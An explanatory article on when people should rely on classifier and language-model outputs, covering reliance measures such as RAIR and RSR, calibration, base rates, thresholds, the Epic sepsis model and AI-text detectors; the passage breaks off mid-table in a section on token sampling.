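# When to rely on the outputs of classifiers and generative language models

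## What is appropriate reliance, and how is it measured?

Appropriate reliance on a machine-learning system means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The idea has roots in research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and it now also applies to people who use diagnostic software or chatbots. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Both do harm, because a doctor can leave a cancer untreated by accepting a wrong "benign" result or by overruling a correct "malignant" one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, found that researchers have paid more attention to overreliance.

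### A classifier and a language model

Take a dark spot on a patient's forearm, and two systems that a dermatologist might consult about it.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, usually with a score for each label. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes one that Vodrahalli and colleagues built, a small image network trained on pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration to predict whether a lesion is malignant. During training, the network scores images whose diagnosis is already known, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its scores closer to those diagnoses. After many rounds, the developers freeze the numbers. For the spot on the forearm, the network might then return 0.82 for "malignant", and software would compare that score with a cut-off to choose a label. Because the list of labels is fixed, a photograph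 of a coffee stain would also get a score. The classifier was right on 83% of the images that Vodrahalli and colleagues showed to 37 dermatologists.

A generative language model (from here on, a language model) produces text one word or word fragment at a time, sampling each from predicted probabilities. Developers first train it to predict the next word or fragment in a very large body of text, using an algorithm that corrects it towards what actually came next. They then usually train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. Many language models also take images, so the dermatologist can upload the photograph and type a question. In the studies that *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* reviews, the question was "Can you guess the most likely diagnosis?"

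A language model answers in prose, which may name one condition or several. In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model*, Mijares, Jairath and colleagues (2025) had two language models produce a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the lesion. The answer is not limited to a fixed list of labels and may come without a score, and because the output is sampled, a second attempt may give a different diagnosis. Frederickson, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GPT Fusion* that language models were still less accurate at diagnosing melanoma than specialised image networks. Even so, users of either system face the same decision about whether to go along with a particular output.

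### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trusting a system from relying on it, which everyday speech does not, and much later work keeps the distinction. The paper defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is an act. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes an intention that the person may or may not act on. An operator can trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or decide that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". People can also rely on someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still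 concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

Lee and See give an industrial example of each kind of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

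### Four outcomes and a rule

Crossing the user's choice with the correctness of the output gives four outcomes.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **User rejects** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table is easy to fill in for the classifier once a biopsy has established the diagnosis. It is harder to fill in for a language model. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that most experiments assume an output is either fully right or fully wrong, and that someone knows which. But a model's paragraph about a lesion can name the right condition and recommend the wrong treatment, and a user who keeps half of it has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected it.

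The table's categories depend on hindsight, which is a deeper problem and affects classifiers just as much. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with identical details, where a system advises that both applicants are unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. If a loan officer followed the advice both times, then by the table's definitions the officer relied appropriately in the first case and overrelied in the second, despite having no way to tell the two apart.

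Fok and Weld therefore propose judging the user's strategy. Under their rule, the user should follow the system when it is likelier to be right than the user is, given what the user can see. If a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the system is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the system, and that choice is still correct on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. The right choice depends heavily on what the user knows. A user may know only the system's past record, or may also know something about the case at hand, as a photographer knows that automatic exposure goes wrong on snow and overrides it there. The advice itself may also be informative. If a system almost never raises a false alarm, the user should accept its alarms but look more closely when it reports that all is clear.

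The rule needs one amendment when errors differ in cost. Suppose the dermatologist suspects melanoma, the classifier returns "benign", and the classifier is right in 80% of such disagreements. Being likelier to be right, it should win. But if a missed melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, then following the classifier has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for doing the biopsy. The dermatologist should do the biopsy. (Often there is a third option, to check before deciding, which has a cost of its own.)

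The table shows how often decisions about reliance turned out right over a series of cases, while users apply the rule to decide whether to rely on the next output. Someone who follows the rule perfectly will still sometimes overrely.

### Calibration and discrimination

To apply the rule, a user has to estimate how likely the output is to be right. Whether a model's confidence score is a good estimate depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct.

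Writers on reliance also apply the word "calibrated" to people. Lee and See call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and by extension a user's reliance is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. A model can be calibrated without its users being calibrated, as an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) shows. Doctors were given diagnostic cases and a simulated assistant that was calibrated by construction. For each case, the researchers drew a confidence figure between 50% and 95%, then made the assistant's diagnosis correct with exactly that probability. The doctors then learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with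 40% otherwise.

Perfectly calibrated confidence scores may still not help a user decide which outputs to check. A classifier that is correct on 70% of lesions and assigns 70% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which lesions it is more likely to have got wrong. The scores lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. A model can also have good discrimination and poor calibration. If it assigned 95% confidence to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones, it would be badly overconfident, but a user who learned the pattern could catch every mistake.

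A user's decisions can discriminate or fail to in the same sense, by accepting right outputs more often than wrong ones.

### Counting changes of mind

Schemmer and colleagues built the measures that many experiments now use. Participants first give their own answer, then see the system's advice, then give a final answer. The researchers set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice coincide, since nobody can tell whether a person who ends up agreeing has relied on the system or on themselves. That leaves the disagreements, and two ratios:

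*Relative AI reliance (RAIR)* = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the user was wrong and the system right

*Relative self-reliance (RSR)* = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the user was right and the system wrong

Suppose a dermatologist reviews a batch of lesions with the classifier. In 20 cases her first answer is wrong and the classifier is right, and she switches in 12 of them, so her RAIR is 12/20, or 60%. In 10 cases she is right and the classifier is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 6, so her RSR is 6/10, also 60%. A perfect score would be 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach that in practice, because some errors are impossible for a person to notice.

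Neither number means much alone. Somebody who always switches scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and somebody who never switches scores the reverse. Somebody who switches at random, however often, gets two scores that add up to about 100%. The dermatologist's scores add up to 120% because she takes the advice in 60% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

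Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier, and picked the reviews so that the advice was wrong half of the time. Participants who saw only the advice had an RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. By the same arithmetic, they followed wrong advice in 28.1% of cases, almost as often as they followed correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates look more like a general reluctance to switch. Among participants who also saw which words had influenced the classifier's output, RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, and RSR was about the same, at 69.5%, so they followed correct advice about eight percentage points more often than wrong advice.

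Studies define reliance differently, so their percentages are not always comparable. Passi and colleagues, for example, count any agreement with a correct output as correct AI reliance, even when the user had the right answer from the start. Percentages calculated this way will be higher than RAIR for the same people.

### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

The dermatologist ends up right in 18 of her 30 disagreements with the classifier (12 good switches and 6 good refusals). If she had followed the classifier every time, she would have been right in 20. Does she follow it too rarely, or in the wrong cases?

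Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to answer this. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the system when the two disagree, which for the dermatologist is 16/30, or 53%. They then compare her score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the system or never following it. Here it is 20.
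- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks the better party in each case. If the images hold enough information to settle every disagreement, it is 30.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the system exactly as often as she did, but chooses the best cases for it. With 16 acceptances, all of them go to correct advice. Of the remaining 14 cases her own answer is right in 10. The total is 26.

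The drop from 30 to 26 is what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, the loss from relying at the wrong rate. The drop from 26 to her actual 18 is discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell the cases apart. They divide both by the difference between baseline and benchmark, here 10, which gives 0.4 and 0.8. Two thirds of her loss comes from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow the classifier. Following it more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes, would recover only a little of her loss.

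The assumption that the images always show whether the classifier's advice is good is optimistic. If they never did, the benchmark would fall to 20, and nobody could do better than to follow the classifier every time. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting the human answers, so the task was poorly suited to studying how people and systems complement each other.

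Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Participants did better with the system than either did alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the system more often than was ideal, but this caused very little of the loss in performance. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, so lowering people's general trust in the system would have addressed the smaller problem.

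The framework has limits, some of which its creators acknowledge. It treats every decision as a choice between the user's answer and the system's, so it does not fit people who settle on a number between the two or edit a draft. Discrimination loss also combines errors in judging the system with errors in judging oneself. A remedy for one loss will probably change the other.

### Why trust scores and agreement rates fall short

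Many experiments report simpler figures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two common ones. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. Neither formula accounts for whether the system was right.

Suppose three users each judge 100 lesions. Each initially agrees with the classifier on 70 and disagrees on 30. The classifier is right on 20 of those 30. User B is the dermatologist from before.

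| User | Switches to right advice (of 20) | Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | Agreement | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Right in the 30 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 86% | 53% | 80% | 100% | 26 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 86% | 53% | 60% | 60% | 18 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 86% | 53% | 30% | 0% | 6 |

The agreement rate and the switch fraction are the same for all three. The switch fraction equals the level of reliance in Guo and colleagues' sense, but without a benchmark it doesn't show whether 53% is too much or too little, and it doesn't depend on which cases the user switched in. The agreement rate is even worse, because 70 of its 86 percentage points come from cases in which the user never had to choose.

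Average trust measures appropriate reliance even less directly. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations changed RAIR by nine points, while average trust barely changed, at 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of trust and their tendency to follow a system's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Trust is therefore related to how often people follow advice, but someone who follows it often may also follow it when it is wrong.

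A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and the overall score for appropriate reliance went up. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without them (40.0%), and the statistical test showed no evidence that the effect of explanations on acceptance depended on whether the advice was right. Explanations had probably made people somewhat more willing to accept any advice, which is enough to raise the overall score when a system is right more often than it is wrong.

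All the better measures require knowing the user's answer before they see the advice, but people seldom write one down before they open a chatbot. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have barely explored measures suited to generated text. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes one that scores how much users rely on a tool during open-ended work, and compares this with how well they can answer questions about the result afterwards. The correlation was weak at −0.145, though slightly stronger than the −0.101 of the best older measure. Some users who relied heavily on the tool to learn still remembered a good deal, so a high score alone does not show that anything went wrong.

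## What can a user conclude from a classifier's output?

Someone deciding whether to accept a classifier's output needs to know how likely that output is to be right. Developers usually publish how often the classifier was right on a set of test cases, which can be a very different number even when the test was fair and the classifier is good.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix sorts test cases by what the classifier predicted and what was true. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) gives the counts needed to fill one in for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. They compared the alerts with what happened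 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the classifier flags. Here it is 843/2,552, or 33%.
- *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Here it is 29,775/35,903, or 83%.
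- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 843/6,971, or 12%.

Positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis, so a nurse can apply it knowing only that there was an alert. Sensitivity and specificity describe how often the classifier is right among patients who have sepsis and among those who don't, and the nurse doesn't know which group the patient is in. The absence of an alert was not very informative, since 5.4% of the patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

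Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The model was right in 80% of hospital stays, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right in 93%.

With more than two labels, the matrix also shows which labels the classifier mixes up, which matters to anyone who counts outputs instead of acting on them one by one. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) examined software that processes recordings from a device worn by a child and labels each voice as the child, another child, a woman or a man. In 6,638 short clips, human listeners' labels showed no correlation (−0.01) between how much the child and other children vocalised. One classifier's labels showed a correlation of 0.39, probably because it mistook some of one child's speech for another's, a kind of error that does not cancel out in a large sample.

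### Base rates

The base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases examined, can change what a positive result means. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and examines 10,000 lesions in each of two places.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 100 | 2,000 |
| Malignant lesions flagged | 95 | 1,900 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 495 | 400 |
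| Positive predictive value | 95/590 = 16% | 1,900/2,300 = 83% |

The classifier is identical in both columns. At a base rate of 1% there are so many benign lesions that a 5% error rate among them produces five times as many flags as the cancers do. In general:

*Positive predictive value* = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Using odds makes the mental arithmetic easier. A positive result multiplies the odds of the condition by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99 (a probability of 16%), and odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4 (83%). By the same calculation, an alert from the Epic model at Michigan roughly doubled the odds of sepsis.

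Negative results become less reliable as the base rate rises. At a base rate of 1%, about one in 1,900 "benign" results is a missed cancer, and at 20% it is one in 77. A user in a specialist clinic therefore has more reason to trust a positive result, and less reason to trust a negative one, than a user of the same classifier in a general screening programme.

How often a classifier's alerts are right depends partly on how common the condition is. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity was then 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 88% at Oregon Health & Science University. Alerts were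 still right less often at MetroHealth (20% of the time, against 26% in Oregon), because only 1.8% of encounters there involved sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

Those percentages treat a whole hospital stay as one case. When Wong, Currey and colleagues instead checked each score above the threshold, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of them. Both calculations are correct, but a nurse who must respond to each alert as it arrives needs the second.

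### What a confidence score measures

A positive predictive value is an average over all flags, and some flags are more likely to be correct than others. The classifier's score is specific to each case. The network gave the spot on the forearm a score of 0.82 for "malignant", but whether that means an 82% chance of cancer depends on how the network produces the score.

A neural network first computes a raw number for each label, called a logit, which can be any size. A function called softmax then turns the logits *z* into scores:

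*score for label k* = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 1.5 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign" into scores of 4.48/5.48 = 0.82 and 1/5.48 = 0.18. The scores are always positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities even when the photograph shows a coffee stain.

Training gives the scores some connection with real frequencies, but the connection can weaken. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image and text classifiers of the time were mostly overconfident, and suggested an explanation. Training penalises a network more when it gives the correct label a lower score. Once a large network labels nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by pushing those scores towards 1. This raises its confidence without necessarily making it more accurate on new cases.

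To measure the problem, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE). The method groups outputs into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

*ECE* = Σₘ (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of outputs in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Take 100 outputs in three bins:

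| Outputs in bin | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 42 (84%) | 11 points | 5.5 |
| 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 20 | 60% | 12 (60%) | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 8.5 percentage points. In this example the highest scores are the most misleading, but a user cannot tell this from the ECE alone.

ECE can also be low even when the scores for a rare condition are bad. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients get a low and accurate probability of disease, while the other 50 get an average of 90% although only half of them are ill. The gap among those 50 is 40 points, but they make up only 5% of the patients, so the ECE is 2 points. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) proposes a variant that gives every bin some weight, however few cases it holds.

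The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. If the two classifiers from the earlier section are both right 70% of the time, the one that always states 70% has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The one that states 95% when right and 90% when wrong does slightly worse, at about 0.24. But relabelling its 95s as 100% and its 90s as 0% would reduce its score to zero, while no relabelling could improve the score of the classifier that always states 70%.

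Developers can often repair calibration with little computation. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that makes the scores best fit labelled cases held back from training. With a temperature of 2, the lesion's logits become 0.75 and 0, and its score for "malignant" falls from 0.82 to 0.68. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted label, so accuracy stays the same. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of cases from least to most suspicious, so it cannot improve discrimination.

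The correction also assumes that later cases resemble the held-back ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when later cases differed.

### Thresholds, deferral and conformal prediction

A classifier turns a score into a label by comparing it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so a classifier has a different confusion matrix at every threshold. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures how well the classifier separates the two groups across all thresholds, so a user who sees only alerts still needs the error rates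 at the threshold in use.

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, as assumed earlier, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Software with a 50% threshold would label a lesion with a 15% probability of melanoma "benign", but the dermatologist should still biopsy it. A user can make this correction only if they can see the score and the score is calibrated.

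A hospital can also use two thresholds and have a person decide the cases between them. Strong and colleagues built such a system for medical reports. It ranks cases by how far the predicted probability is from 50% and passes the closest ones to people, as many as staff time and risk tolerance allow. This ranking suits tasks where both kinds of error are equally serious, but in the melanoma example above, the doubtful cases are those with a predicted probability near 9%.

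Deferring a classifier's low-confidence cases to people helps only if people do better on those cases. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect that they do. The study compared 13 image classifiers with three sets of human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles. Every classifier was more accurate overall (84.5% to 90.0%, against about 82% for people), but people were more accurate on the images where the classifiers had low confidence. The classifiers also tended to make the same mistakes as each other and different ones from people, so a person probably gives a better second opinion than another classifier. Deferral does not catch mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence, because the system never passes those cases to a person.

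Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%. In a common version, developers take labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on and calculate 1 minus the score of the true label for each. They use one of these values as a cut-off; with 99 cases and a 90% target, it is the 90th smallest. For each new case, they list every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.70, the list includes every label scoring at least 0.30. A lesion that scores 0.82 for "malignant" and 0.18 for "benign" gets only "malignant". A lesion with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 gets both labels, which is a reasonable signal to ask a person.

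On average, at least 90% of lists are guaranteed to contain the true label, provided the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, though a poor classifier will produce long, unhelpful lists. The 90% is not guaranteed for any particular patient or type of patient. If 10% of lesions are malignant, the lists could omit the true label for every malignant lesion and still meet the target, as long as they included it for every benign one. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each label, if they have enough malignant examples.

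### Distribution shift and shortcut features

All these figures come from past cases. Any of them can be wrong if there is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan.

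The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests, from slightly worse than guessing to as good as the company had stated. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This also limits the base-rate formula, which treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, because a hospital with more sepsis may also have patients whose sepsis is harder to recognise.

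Shift can also happen at a single hospital within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling routine surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. Still, a jump in how often a classifier gives a label is a warning, and staff can notice it before anyone knows the true diagnoses.

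A different failure comes from shortcut features, which go with the right label in the data but are not what the user wants the classifier to detect. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics for patients with sepsis because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion. Wong, Currey and colleagues name this as a possible cause of the model's poor results. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged at Michigan, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and those are the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

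The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. When it caught 60% of cases, still only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. That may be acceptable if an alert prompts a quick look at the patient, but it would be a poor basis for starting treatment automatically.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers and admissions staff face similar questions with software that labels text as human or AI-written. A false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native writers. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After an AI revised the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors apparently treated plain, repetitive English as a sign of AI, which makes them unreliable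 for people who are still learning the language.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested the role of style more directly, using 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each before and after a professional editor polished the English. Both versions had the same author and content, so a detector that responded only to who wrote the text should have scored them alike. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. The changes were large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors.

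The differences between detectors were much larger, with false-positive rates on the unedited manuscripts ranging from 0.0% to 100.0%. Park and colleagues used public detectors with their standard settings, and the four that flagged almost everything rely on simple measures of how predictable the words are. General statements about "AI detectors" are therefore of little use to someone interpreting a particular detector's output.

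Commercial detectors now do far better on ordinary essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on applications to a US master's programme whose applicants each submitted at least five essays. The essays from 2020 to 2022 predate wide use of ChatGPT, so nearly every flag on them must be false.

| What counts as a flag | False positives per essay | False positives per applicant |
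|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The error rate depends on how a detector is used as well as which detector it is. Counting Pangram's "mixed" results as flags raises its false positives more than tenfold, and testing several essays gives an honest applicant more chances to be flagged. Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants were falsely flagged more often, in contrast to the 2023 result.

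The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of essays written by AI. In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged 29.4% of essays under its strict label. If it still wrongly flags at most 0.3% of human essays, no more than about one flag in a hundred is false. But suppose AI wrote only 1% of the essays in a teacher's class, and a detector catches 90% of those. About 75% of its flags would be right if its false-positive rate were 0.3%, but only about 25% if the rate were 2.8%.

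*Who Wrote This?* points out that a score such as "98% AI-generated" may mean that there is a 98% probability that AI wrote the text or that 98% of the text looks AI-written. A reader who does not know which is meant cannot tell whether the score is calibrated.

### What people do with confidence labels

Scores affect decisions only through the people who read them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label was appropriate on eight puzzles (high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice), reversed on seven, and "medium" on five.

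Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice when the confidence labels fitted, but by 2 points when the labels were reversed. People were more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice when the advice came with high confidence. They also rejected correct advice that came with low confidence. In the mislabelled cases, people who had started with a wrong answer stuck to a wrong answer more often than they switched to the right one.

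Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "well-calibrated", but calibration normally describes frequencies over many outputs, so a single output cannot be calibrated. They varied something closer to discrimination. Every participant saw both kinds of label from the same system, so the 20 points are the gain on puzzles where the label was fitting, and no real system could give only fitting labels. The label was fitting on eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, barely better than chance, yet it still influenced people. The puzzles also differed between conditions and came in a fixed order, which may account for some of the difference.

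The experiment had no condition without labels, so it cannot show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it. It does suggest that displaying scores can do harm when they are poor at separating right outputs from wrong ones, and that designers should test for this first. However, Fregosi and colleagues cite evidence that poor calibration can help. In work by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerating a system's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, perhaps because people do not take probabilities at face value. Exaggerated scores can still rank outputs correctly, whereas the mislabelled puzzles reversed the ranking.

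### When a published error rate justifies reliance

A published error rate supports relying on a new output if the task is the same, the test labels were correct, the test cases were representative, and the model has not changed.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on abstracts of research papers. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of human-written abstracts that an AI had lightly edited, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80%. These flags would be correct under a rule against any use of AI but false accusations under a rule against having AI write the paper, so an error rate measured for one rule is no guide to the other.

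**Correct labels** have to come from a source independent of the classifier. For skin lesions, a biopsy provides them. For sepsis, experts disagree about the definition, and part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's arose because Epic had used billing codes. The University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers considered these codes imprecise. For recent writing, there may be no way to establish the correct labels. The two detectors flagged 9% to 15% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and nobody knows how many of those flags were wrong.

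**Representative cases.** *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false positives from GPTZero or Pangram on 200 human-written texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and Wikipedia pages. That result is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%, and the texts may not resemble a student's essay. Results also depend on which cases a study excludes. Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before the second Epic model could give a usable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

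A performance figure applies to a user's model only if the model is unchanged, including its threshold and any local adjustments. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of Epic's model and more than 100 were still using the first, so a figure for "the Epic model" could apply to either. Even with the second version, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed a larger share of cases than Emory did.

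When a published figure can't be relied on, a local test can replace it. If a hospital follows up 100 alerts and finds that 20 were correct, it knows the positive predictive value to within about eight percentage points. Estimating how many cases the classifier misses takes more work, because staff must also follow up patients without alerts, very few of whom will have the condition.

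## In what sense is a language model a classifier, and where does the comparison fail?

A published error rate can justify relying on a classifier because the classifier does the same task every time, with the same list of labels. A language model is also a classifier in a narrow sense. Its labels are tokens (words and word fragments), and it classifies a text by which token comes next. Much of what a user can infer from a classifier's scores also holds for predicting the next token, but much less of it holds for the generated sentences and paragraphs that people read.

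### Choosing one token at a time

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given a text, it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as in a classifier of skin lesions. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose someone asks which city is the capital of France. With invented numbers, one run might go like this:

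| Answer so far | Most probable next tokens | Token drawn |
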